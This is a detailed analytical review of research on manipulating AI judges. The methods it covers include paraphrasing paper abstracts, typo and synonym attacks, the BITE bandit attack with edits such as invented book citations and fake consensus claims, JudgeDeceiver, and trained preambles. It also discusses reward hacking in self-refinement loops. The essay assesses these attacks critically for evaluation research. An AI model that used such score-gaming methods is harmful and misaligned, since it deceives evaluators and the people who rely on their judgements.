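The successful attacks raised the score by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Unlike Kaneko's averages, these exclude papers for which the attack failed. The most effective strategy was to write a new abstract from a summary, so the results also overstate how much a strict paraphrase can raise the score.

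The marks for individual criteria are better evidence of a judge exploit than anything in Kaneko's study. After a successful attack, the judges also gave higher marks for soundness, which covers whether the methods and evidence support the claims. A clearer abstract may deserve a higher mark for presentation, but it cannot make an experiment sounder. It might, however, correct a misunderstanding that had led the judge to mark the experiment down.

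Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, criticise Kaneko's attack as expensive and too narrow, because it changes only the abstract and learns only from scores. Their loop can reframe the whole paper and uses the text of the reviews. It raised three judges' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, less than the 1.4 to 2.2 points that Kaneko's commercial attacker models gained at ICLR, even though it had more freedom. The studies used different judges and papers, but one likely reason is that Yang, Sha and colleagues chose papers with middling scores, which had less to gain from regression to the mean.

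### Typos, synonyms and biblical style

Spelling mistakes, unlike paraphrases, can't improve a paper. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five standard attacks developed against older language software. Two insert typos or stray punctuation, two replace words with near-synonyms, and one rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible. To choose where to make changes, the program first asks the judge for a review and finds passages in the paper whose wording recurs in that review. It then tries changes to these passages and keeps the version with the highest score. Unlike Kaneko's loop, it has no attacker model that analyzes earlier scores.

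The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, all now outdated. They scored each paper on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. An attack counted as a success if it raised the total, out of 80, by at least one point. On 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023, the success rate ranged from 71 to 92 per cent, depending on the attack and the judge. The total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per aspect. Results on 427 older papers were similar.

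A program that can choose from the scores of dozens of versions can easily find one that gains a point on one of eight aspects. Lin and colleagues argue that the rises are not random, because a statistical test found that scores were significantly higher after the attack than before. But if the score after the attack is the highest from the search and the score before it is a single reading, such a test will find a difference even when the edits do nothing. The gains from different edits are also suspiciously similar. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, typos raised the total by 3.4 points, synonyms by 3.6 or 3.8 and biblical style by 3.6. If the judge were reacting to the edits themselves, their effects would probably vary more. Luck may well explain much of the gain. Any gain from typos that luck doesn't explain must be a judge exploit, since no competent reviewer would raise a score for typos.

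Lin and colleagues also ran a user study with 31 master's and doctoral students. In one task, the students saw a clean paper beside an altered one and had to say which was altered. In another, they knew that a paper had been altered and had to find the altered paragraph.

| Attack | Correct paper | Correct paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 62% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation (PuncAttack) | 88% | 69% |
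| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 63% | 26% |
| Synonyms (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 8% |
| Biblical style (StyleAdv) | 73% | 21% |

Guessing between two papers would achieve 50 per cent, so the students could not detect the second kind of synonym attack at all. Typos were easy to find for anyone who knew to look for them. The study measured whether people notice the manipulation, but like Kaneko's ratings, it did not measure whether they would give the altered paper a higher score.

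The synonym attacks also expose a weakness in Kaneko's filter. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses the claim. Yet the sentences it altered averaged a BERTScore of 0.98 against the originals, far above Kaneko's threshold of 0.85. Even human reviews of different papers scored about 0.85 against each other. BERTScore values depend on the language model used to compute them, so figures from the two studies may not be directly comparable. Kaneko acknowledges that the measure may not fully capture whether two academic claims are equivalent. The evidence that Kaneko's attack preserves meaning therefore comes mainly from the three students and their 64 abstracts.

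## How much do deliberately chosen changes of style add?

Kaneko's attacker model could paraphrase an abstract in any way, so the results don't show which kinds of change raised the score. BITE, an attack that Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses from a fixed list of eight edits. They also ran the attack without the statistical routine that picks the edits and without the list, so it is possible to estimate how much each adds.

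### How BITE picks an edit

The routine treats the choice of edit as a *contextual bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees information before each play that may help predict the payouts. In BITE, the machines are the edits, the information is the question and the current answer, and the payout is the change in the judge's score.

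The eight edits come from earlier research on what judges tend to favour:

- a more cheerful tone
- extra length without new information
- light formatting, such as headings or bold type
- conversion of the answer into structured data
- an emoji
- a loosely related but irrelevant detail
- a claim that many others agree or approve
- a reference to an invented book

The attack starts with one answer and its score, and runs for 25 rounds:

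1. BITE takes an answer at random from a pool of the best answers so far, which holds at most three.
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts the question and this answer into a list *x*.
3. The selection rule, LinUCB, picks an edit, and a helper model applies it.
4. The judge scores the new answer. The reward is this score minus the score of the answer from step 1.
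5. LinUCB updates its record for that edit. The new answer joins the pool, and if the pool now holds four, the lowest scorer drops out.

LinUCB picks the edit *b* with the highest value of

*xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)*

The first term is the predicted change in score, where *θ_b* holds one weight for each number in *x*. The second is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by the constant *α*, which is large when BITE has rarely tried edit *b* on similar answers. For each edit, BITE keeps a matrix *A_b*, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector *v_b*, which starts at zero. After using the edit, BITE adds *xxᵀ* to *A_b* and the reward times *x* to *v_b*, then computes the new weights as *θ_b = A_b⁻¹v_b*.

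The rule is easier to follow if *x* has length 1 and stays the same in every round. After *n* tries of an edit, the prediction is then the total reward divided by *n* + 1, and the bonus is *α* divided by √(*n* + 1). Here is an invented example with *α* = 1:

| Edit | Tries | Total change in score | Prediction | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Extra length | 3 | +2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
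| Cheerful tone | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Structured data | 1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

LinUCB would add another emoji. Extra length has the same prediction, but three tries have left less uncertainty about it.

This simplified version is probably close to what BITE does on a single question. Yang and colleagues found that the embeddings of the first and last answers had an average similarity above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. The context therefore changes little from round to round, and BITE behaves much like an ordinary bandit that ignores context. With 25 rounds and eight edits, it can try each edit about three times.

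The reward is also noisier than it needs to be, because BITE reuses the earlier answer's score from the pool instead of having the judge score the answer again. If the answer entered the pool because of a lucky score, every later edit to it will seem worse than it is.

The algorithm does not carry any of this learning from one question to the next. Before the first round, the published version resets *A_b* and *v_b* for every edit, and the appendix does not mention keeping them between questions. The experiments therefore did not test an attacker who learns about a judge over several submissions.

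### What the regret bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on BITE's *regret*. In each round, regret is the gap between the expected reward of the best available edit and that of the edit BITE picked, and the theorem limits the total over all rounds. With *d* numbers in the embedding, *K* edits and *T* rounds, the limit grows roughly as

*dK√T + ζdKT*

where *ζ* measures how far the judge's real behaviour departs from the linear model behind LinUCB. If the linear model is exactly right, *ζ* is 0 and the limit on the average regret per round shrinks as *T* grows. Otherwise the second term grows in step with the number of rounds, and the limit per round never falls to zero.

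According to the embedding model's documentation, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, it represents a text as 384 numbers. That makes *dK* = 384 × 8 = 3,072, a very large number for 25 rounds. The proof gives an explicit limit that allows a direct check:

*regret ≤ 2α√(2dKT ln(1 + T))*

In the most favourable case, the judge's scores contain no noise and the linear model is exactly right. The theorem then sets *α* equal to *S*, the largest effect it allows an edit to have. With *S* = 1 point, the limit is 2 × √(2 × 3,072 × 25 × ln 26), or about 1,415 points. But making the worst choice in every round would lose at most 2 points each time, or 50 points in total, so the theorem rules out nothing at 25 rounds.

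In this favourable case, the limit would take about 68,000 rounds to drop below the worst possible total, or about 2,700 questions if the memory carried over between them. Most of the excess comes from the embedding, because the proof counts all 384 dimensions although 25 observations can cover at most 25 of them. Even with a single dimension, the limit would be about 72 points, still above 50.

The theorem also prescribes a larger *α* for noisier scores, which makes the problem worse. If the scores had a standard deviation of half a point, *α* would have to be about 50. The bonus would then far exceed any realistic change in score, and BITE would mostly rotate through the menu. Yang and colleagues do not list the *α* they used among the experiment's main settings.

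The method may still work even though its guarantee is vacuous. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, found that simple numerical bandits working on text embeddings matched or beat solutions based on language models at a fraction of the cost, and that changing the number of embedding dimensions shifts the balance between trying new options and repeating good ones. Whether BITE learns anything useful in 25 rounds has to be judged from the experiments.

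### Gains on chatbot answers

The main experiments used questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, two benchmarks for ranking chatbots. The five judges date from late 2024 and 2025, and newer models have replaced them. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with the red-teaming methods PAIR and TAP, and gave each method 25 interactions. The table shows the average rise in score.

| Judge | BITE | PAIR | TAP |
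|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

BITE came first with every judge, but with DeepSeek-R1 it beat PAIR by only 0.05 points. TAP may have done badly because it uses many of its 25 attempts on variants that it then discards. The comparison with prompt injection is less fair, because each injection got only one attempt. The injections still raised scores by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

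Yang and colleagues describe the gains as 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale, but the table probably mixes two kinds of score. Pointwise judges gave marks from 1 to 9. Pairwise judging counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, or up to 2 points either way on Arena-Hard. A separate test with the Qwen judge found gains of 2.69 pointwise and 1.42 pairwise, which average 2.06, close to the 2.01 in the table. The pointwise gains alone were larger than the reported 1 to 2 points, with the average mark rising from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard.

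These are *best-so-far* scores, the highest that any version had received up to that round. They can never fall, so a rising curve doesn't prove that the edits help. Noise in the judge's scoring also pushes them up, because the highest score is kept even if it was high by chance.

The success rate depends on a similarly generous rule. Yang and colleagues first define success as any score higher than the original answer's. If an unchanged answer had a one in five chance of beating its first score each time the judge marked it again, it would have a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one "success" in 25 tries. For some results they use a stricter rule, under which the score must rise by at least one point in pointwise judging, or the verdict must flip in the attacker's favour in pairwise judging. BITE's lowest rate under this rule is 65 per cent, for open-ended AlpacaEval questions in pairwise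 judging, which may be the source of the "exceeding 65%" in their abstract.

BITE doesn't need a strong language model to make the edits. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model from 2024, and replacing it with GPT-4.1 nano raised the pointwise gain with the Qwen judge only from 2.69 to 2.87. By contrast, small models did poorly in the loops where a language model has to interpret the scores itself.

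Yang and colleagues also compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses the judge's internal parameters. On three small open judges, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing in 25 steps, while BITE gained 1.5 to 2.0 points. They state that BITE wins even when JudgeDeceiver gets its full 600 steps. Their figures support this for two of the judges, but with Qwen3-8B, JudgeDeceiver reached 2.00 and BITE 1.91.

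### Factual questions

Style should matter less when a question has a definite answer. Yang and colleagues therefore split the benchmarks into factual and open-ended questions, and compared BITE with three simpler methods. The first asks a language model once to make the answer clearer and more helpful without changing its meaning. The second repeats this request for 25 rounds with the same kind of pool as BITE. The third uses BITE's menu but picks edits at random. The table shows the average rise in pointwise marks.

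| Questions | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, factual | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, factual | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

The gains were larger on factual questions. BITE raised the judge's score by at least one point in about 96 per cent of factual cases on both benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that style can distort how a judge assesses factual correctness.

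Low starting scores are another possible explanation for the difference between the two types of question. The scale ends at 9, so the factual answers could rise by an average of 3.82 only if they had started at an average of 5.18 or less. The judges had therefore rated many of them poorly, which left more room for the scores to rise and perhaps for the answers to improve. A single polite request for clarity already raised the score by 2.17 points, and luck can explain little of that because there was only one new version to choose from. Yang and colleagues did not check which answers were correct before or after the edits, so the scores do not separate answers that became easier to follow from wrong answers that became more impressive.

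The mathematics experiment by Hwang and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because all the solutions were wrong and stayed wrong. Scores rose much less in that experiment. Hwang and colleagues also found that several persuasion techniques together distorted scores more than one alone. BITE can also combine edits, because each round starts from an answer that earlier rounds may have altered.

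### How much the choice of edit adds

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used MLR-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research by AI systems, with papers by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They discuss the experiment as a test of whether authors could inflate the scores of their submissions. In their appendix, however, they describe the edited text as a review of the paper. If that is accurate, the results are weak evidence of what editing the paper itself would achieve, but they can still be used to compare the methods.

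| Judge | Start | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

With DeepSeek-R1, the score rose by 7.63 − 5.67 = 1.96 points, which splits into three parts:

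- Repeated rewriting gained 6.84 − 5.67 = 1.17 points, or 60 per cent of the total. It requires no knowledge of the judge's biases.
- The menu of style edits, used at random, added 7.31 − 6.84 = 0.47 points, or 24 per cent.
- The bandit's choice among those edits added 7.63 − 7.31 = 0.32 points, or 16 per cent.

Averaged over the five judges, the shares are almost the same, but the total gain varies greatly from judge to judge. With o3-mini, the gain was only 0.24 points, of which 0.10 came from repeated rewriting, none from the random edits and 0.14 from the bandit. A lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't fully explain this small gain, since Llama 3.3's scores started higher and still rose by 0.48. A general insensitivity to style doesn't explain it either, because o3-mini's scores for chatbot answers rose by 1.36.

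All three methods keep the best of 25 new versions, so luck inflates all their scores. Luck can account for part of the 1.17 points, but it largely cancels out when one method is compared with another. The menu still has a built-in advantage because its eight kinds of edit produce more varied texts than one request repeated 25 times, and the best of a varied set tends to score higher even if the average is no better.

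The bandit adds little compared with the spread in the results. For DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviations are 0.23 with random edits and 0.29 with BITE, and the two averages differ by 0.32. Yang and colleagues do not report how many papers or runs these figures are based on, so a proper significance test is not possible. But BITE scored higher than random edits with all five judges, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if the bandit added nothing and the five results were independent.

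On the chatbot questions, the bandit added even less, between 0.04 and 0.12 points in pointwise judging. Yang and colleagues also compared BITE's final answers directly with those from random edits. BITE's answer won or tied in 90.9 per cent of comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.105. If a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, BITE won about 20 per cent of the comparisons, lost 9 per cent and tied the other 71 per cent.

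Two other measures that Yang and colleagues offer as signs of learning are weak evidence. One is the average score of the pool, which they take to show that BITE finds good answers consistently rather than a single lucky one. But the program never rescores the answers in the pool and always drops the lowest-scoring one, so once the pool is full its average can't fall either. The other is the uncertainty bonus, which shrank steadily over the 25 rounds. The bonus depends only on which edits BITE has tried on which answers, so it would shrink in the same way if the judge gave random scores.

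### What each judge rewards

To find out which features of style each judge favours, Yang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the data from all the attacks on it:

*Δs = β₀ + β₁Δf₁ + … + βₘΔfₘ + ε*

*Δs* is the change in score since the original answer, each *Δf* is the change in one of 18 features, such as the number of list items, and *ε* is the part of *Δs* that the features do not explain. A positive *β* means that more of that feature goes with a higher score when the other features stay the same.

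All five judges gave higher scores to longer texts and to italics, but they differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B scored texts with special characters higher, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored them lower. An attacker who used a fixed set of style changes would therefore gain points from some judges and lose them with others, which is the argument for learning during the attack which changes each judge rewards. These differences also fit the finding that BITE's gains often fail to transfer between judges.

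The regression cannot prove that length itself raises the score. Several of the available edits lengthen the answer, including the invented reference and the irrelevant detail, and any of these might raise the score for another reason. Later versions also tend to be longer because edits accumulate, and BITE builds them from answers it kept for their high scores. Style control, which subtracts the estimated effect of features like these from the score, hardly reduced BITE's gains.

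The bias towards longer answers may also be fading in the best models. Xu (2026), in *Ask the Right Comparison*, found it was strong in cheap and mid-range judges. Correcting for it raised recall, the share of the truly best candidates that the ranking identified, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.84–1.0. The frontier judges in the study showed little of this bias and already ranked accurately. An attack that relies on length might therefore gain less from a current frontier judge than it did from the judges of 2025.

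### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Yang and colleagues present all eight edits as changes of style that leave the meaning intact, but citing an invented book makes a false claim about the evidence for an answer. Their description is more plausible for formatting or an emoji. In the tenant's statement, the equivalent of the invented book would be a citation to a housing-law manual that does not exist. A human adjudicator might believe that citation too, which would make it persuasion, while an emoji that gained a point would almost certainly be a judge exploit. The claim of popular support can be a remark about how earlier evaluators rated the answer, which comes close to prompt injection. BITE's average gain combines the effects of all these edits.

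Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how well each kind of edit preserved the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. No human readers checked the edited answers. Extra length and structured data scored 1.00, the irrelevant detail 0.95, the cheerful tone 0.89 and the invented reference 0.72. These ratings cover single edits, but a final answer may contain several.

For the final answers, they relied on embedding similarity, which averaged 0.92 on AlpacaEval and 0.91 on Arena-Hard. The embedding model cuts off everything after the first 256 word pieces, roughly 200 English words. BITE puts its invented references at the end, so this check would miss them in a longer answer.

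## How many rounds and queries does a large gain take?

BITE sends the judge about 26 queries per answer and Kaneko's paraphrasing attack sends about 2,000 per abstract, yet the reported gains are similar. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran a much shorter loop, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 editing college application essays on the advice of a judge that used the same model. The table counts every call to the judge, including any needed to score the starting text.

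| Loop | Rounds | New versions | Queries | Scale | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay editing (Pan and colleagues) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 to 10 | No figure given |
| BITE, pointwise (Yang and colleagues) | 25 | 25 | 26 | 1 to 9 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| BITE, pairwise, AlpacaEval | 25 | 25 | 52 | −1 to 1 | 1.1 |
| BITE, pairwise, Arena-Hard | 25 | 25 | 52 | −2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrasing attack, ICLR format (Kaneko) | 32 | 256 | 2,048 | 0 to 10 | 1.0 to 2.2 |

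Pairwise judging doubles BITE's queries because the judge compares each pair in both orders. Kaneko's figure of 2,048 leaves out the first eight paraphrases, which get one score each. The true number may still be lower, because the filter discards some candidates before they reach the judge. Kaneko calls this number of queries acceptable compared with older attacks on language models, two of which need about 6,400 and 250,000 evaluations.

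The rows are not directly comparable. A two-point rise is a quarter of a 1-to-9 scale but a fifth of a 0-to-10 scale. Kaneko chose papers with low scores, which tend to rise on a second reading. Kaneko also changed only the abstract, while BITE could add headings and made-up references anywhere in an answer. Queries differ in how much work they involve, since Kaneko's judge reads a whole paper and writes a review. The essay loop always continued from its latest draft, whereas the other two report the highest score they found, which is partly due to luck.

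None of these loops ran against a judge released in 2026. The five-round attack on abstracts by Li, Zhang and colleagues did include one, GPT 5.4 Mini, but it is a small model, so it remains unclear how many rounds a 2026 flagship model would require. The evidence lags behind new models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists GPT-4o, JudgeLM-13B and OpenChat-3.5 among the judges in the comparison of 15 attacks by Li, Xu and colleagues.

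### How much of the gain comes early

Yang and colleagues found that a single plain rewrite achieved 72 to 83 per cent of the gain from 25 rounds of plain rewriting when judging was pointwise, and 63 to 70 per cent when it was pairwise.

The attacker model writes that first version before it receives any score. Most of the gain from plain rewriting therefore comes from the model's existing ability to produce good or impressive writing, and the judge's feedback can explain only the rest.

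With BITE's menu of style edits, more of the gain comes in the later rounds. One plain rewrite gained about half as much as BITE did in 25 rounds of pointwise judging, and between a third and 60 per cent as much in pairwise judging. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a roughly comparable result for an older judge, Llama 3.1 8B. It first applied text edits at a standard strength, such as a fixed density of citation markers, and then used a search to choose the strength. The search increased the edits' effect on the scores by 30 to 70 per cent.

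Other loops show a similar pattern. In Madaan and colleagues' sentence-writing task, the first of three rounds produced 55 per cent of the total gain. In the essay experiment, human ratings of GPT-3.5's edits stopped improving after one round on most criteria, or later fell, although the judge in the loop kept giving high scores.

Kaneko reports that scores kept rising over the 32 rounds with all five attacker models. Kaneko chose 32 after also trying 16 and 64 rounds on a separate set of 64 manuscripts. A longer run keeps everything a shorter one has found, so its best score can't be lower. The choice of 32 suggests that another 32 rounds raised scores too little to be worth running.

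An attack that doesn't start from a language model's sense of style can be slow to begin. Yang and colleagues report the following gains for JudgeDeceiver, which works from the judge's internal parameters, against two small open judges:

| Steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

### How much of the best score is luck

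A loop that keeps the highest scorer will show a gain even if no version is better than any other. Suppose *n* texts all have the same true score *q*, and the judge's scores vary independently around *q*, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The probability that a single score is less than *z* standard deviations above *q* is *Φ(z)*, where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all *n* scores are below that level is *Φ(z)ⁿ*.

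For 25 texts, this probability reaches one half when *Φ(z)* = 0.5^(1/25) = 0.973, which gives *z* = 1.92. The best score is therefore more than 1.92 standard deviations too high half the time. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.97 standard deviations, or 0.98 points when *σ* = 0.5.

Averaging *N* scores for each text reduces the standard deviation to *σ/√N*, and the excess shrinks in proportion. The table shows the expected excess for *σ* = 0.5.

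| Equally good texts | One score each | Average of eight scores each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

Kaneko's design corresponds to the bottom right cell. If Kaneko had instead used the 2,048 queries to score 2,048 texts once each, the expected excess would have been about 1.7 points. The figures are only approximate for real judges, which usually give whole numbers and can't exceed the top of the scale. BITE's final answers averaged about 8.5 out of 9, so the maximum score will have cut off some of its gain from luck.

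Chance could explain all the gains from repeated plain rewriting after the first round. On the four sets of questions, the other 24 rounds added between 0.19 and 0.85 points in pointwise judging. Even if later rewrites were no better than the first, chance variation with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.43 points could produce these gains.

The best score so far would rise steeply and then flatten even if the judge gave random marks, so a curve with this shape does not show that the attacker model is learning. For equally good texts, the best score's expected excess over the average after four rounds is already more than half of its expected excess after 25.

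In practice some versions do deserve higher scores than others. Call a text's average over endless calls its true score, and suppose that true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *τ*. The expected share of the winner's lead over the average version that would survive more scoring is then

*τ² / (τ² + σ²/N)*

If *τ* and *σ* are both 0.5, half of the lead remains when each text is scored once, and 89 per cent remains when each is scored eight times. What remains may still come from exploiting the judge, because the judge's true score can differ from the text's quality.

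### Which studies scored the winner again

Correcting the selection bias takes few extra queries. Once the loop has chosen its winner, the researcher sends that text to the judge again and discards the winning score. The noise in the new scores did not affect the selection, so it is zero on average. With *σ* = 0.5, the average of eight new scores has a standard error of 0.18 points. The starting text also needs new scores if it was included because its first score was low. The researcher also has to accept the result, because picking the best of several rescored finalists would bring back some of the bias.

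Yang and colleagues' main results for BITE use the highest score from the search rather than a new score for the final answer. Their test of whether successes carry over to other judges assumes a 100 per cent success rate on the original judge, although some of those successes would probably disappear if that judge scored the answers again. They use new verdicts to compare BITE's final answers directly with those of simpler methods, but these comparisons don't show how much the answers improved on the originals. Kaneko doesn't make clear whether the published scores come from the search or from a new scoring afterwards.

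Li, Zhang and colleagues rescored both versions of each paper eight times, which makes their smaller gains more credible. Rescoring is hardly necessary for Pan and colleagues' essay loop because it never selected a draft for its score. They also had a separate copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts.

### What one score can teach

The judge's feedback also limits how fast the attacker model can learn. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A judge that picks one of *k* labels can convey at most log₂ *k* bits per query. That is 1 bit for win or lose, 1.6 if ties are possible, and 3.2 for a mark from 1 to 9. An average of eight ICLR ratings can take 41 values and so convey up to 5.4 bits, but it requires eight queries, so the attacker model receives at most 0.7 bits per query.

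Real judges convey less, because they use some marks far more often than others and part of every mark is noise. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two equally promising edits a judge prefers, and each verdict is right 80 per cent of the time. One verdict then provides

*1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.28 bits*

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general limit on attacks of this kind. If the attacker wants to identify a hidden property with an error probability of at most *ε*, and no query reveals more than *I* bits about it, they state that the number of queries *N* must satisfy

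*N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I*

The theorem assumes that the property stays fixed throughout the attack and that each reply depends only on the query, the property and fresh randomness. The attacker may base each query on earlier replies.

The formula is wrong as a lower limit on the number of yes-or-no questions. If a judge's verdict is always right, one query settles which of two edits it prefers, but the formula requires at least seven for an error of 1 per cent. If verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula requires 16 queries for an error of 5 per cent, but the majority of seven independent verdicts is wrong only 3.3 per cent of the time. The proof derives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty and then uses it as a lower limit on the information required.

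Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for *K* equally likely possibilities, which rests on a standard result called Fano's inequality and does hold:

*N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I*

BITE has eight edits, each of which can be present or absent in an answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. An attacker with no prior knowledge of which combination the judge scores highest needs at least 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2 bits to identify it with at most a 10 per cent chance of error. Two queries could in principle provide this much information if the judge gave noiseless scores from 1 to 9. At 0.28 bits per query, the attacker would need at least 23 queries, nearly all of BITE's query budget.

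However, a loop can raise the score without identifying the best combination. It may find a good version by chance, and even before the first query, a language model can predict fairly well what judges will score highly. The bound therefore limits how much a loop can learn about a judge, but it doesn't set a minimum number of queries for a gain.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on three other tasks: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, getting past safety rules, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the probabilities behind it, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries. If the theory holds for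 judges, one that shows its reasoning should be easier to exploit than one that gives only a score, but Kaneko and Baldwin did not test judges.

### What 2,048 reviews would cost

Providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose a paper and the reviewing instructions total 15,000 tokens and each review is 1,000. Over 2,048 reviews, the judge reads 30.7 million tokens and writes 2.05 million. For comparison, suppose the tenant's statement and the judge's instructions total 1,000 tokens and each reply is 300.

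List prices change often and vary more than tenfold between small and large models. The prices below are assumed round numbers that span this range.

| Assumed price per million tokens, read / written | 2,048 paper reviews | 2,048 scores for the tenant's statement |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 / $2 | $12 | $2 |
| $3 / $15 | $123 | $15 |
| $5 / $25 | $205 | $26 |

At the middle price, attaching the whole paper each time the attacker model writes a paraphrase would add about $12. If the judge also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each review, the cost of the reviews would rise from $123 to about $277.

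These sums are small compared with a disputed deposit of £900 or the value of an accepted paper. Access to the judge is a tighter constraint than money. If a website graded ten drafts a day, Kaneko's queries would take 205 days and BITE's would take three.

### Methods that pay once

Like prompt optimisation, some attacks do all their searching in advance. The simplest uses a universal phrase, a few words that raise the score of any answer they are added to. One published search builds the phrase word by word, trying about 20,000 words in each of four positions on *n* sample answers. This takes about 20,000 × 4 × *n* queries, or 40 million for 500 samples.

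A more economical approach is to train a model to write instructions. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write a preamble, a set of instructions that a second model receives before it answers a question. Nobody edits the answer afterwards. Each training step works as follows:

1. The preamble model reads a question and writes two different preambles.
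2. The answering model, which does not change during training, answers the question once under each.
3. The judge marks both answers from 1 to 10.
4. The training program adjusts the preamble model to favour the preamble whose answer scored higher.

For preambles *p* and *p′* whose answers score *R* and *R′*, training minimises

*[R − R′ − β(ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′)))]²*

where *π* is the probability that the preamble model now gives to a text and *π₀* is the probability it gave before training. The constant *β* limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. With *β* = 0.03, as in the experiments, a difference of one point between the answers corresponds to a difference of 1/0.03 = 33 in the logarithms. That is an enormous shift, so fluent language hardly constrains the preambles. Some of them repeated the same phrases many times, and when the preamble model received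 no instructions of its own, some turned into apparently meaningless characters. They still raised the scores.

Training took at most 1,000 steps with 64 questions each, or 128,000 queries, and cost about $500. Alazraki and colleagues estimate that searching for a universal phrase with 500 to 1,000 samples would cost several thousand dollars. At their price per query, 40 million queries would cost about $156,000, so the difference in cost may be much larger than they suggest.

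The preambles' scores are averages over five runs on questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark not used in training. Selecting scores that were high by chance therefore does not inflate the results. The judge was Command R+, a 2024 model.

| Answering model | No attack | Universal phrase | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.41 | 7.93 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.92 | 8.18 |
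| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

The comparison favours the preambles, because the phrase was taken unchanged from earlier work on a different set of conversations. Even so, with Llama, the preambles gained only 0.05 points more than the phrase. Their largest gain, 0.64 points, is well below the gain BITE reports, though part of that difference is probably due to luck in BITE's scores.

Training the model took 128,000 queries, but a user of the trained model needs none for a new text. The training total equals the budget of Kaneko's attack on 63 papers or of BITE on about 4,900 answers. The preambles don't have to depend on the question. When the preamble model received only a general instruction, Command R7B still scored 7.76, which keeps nearly three quarters of the gain.

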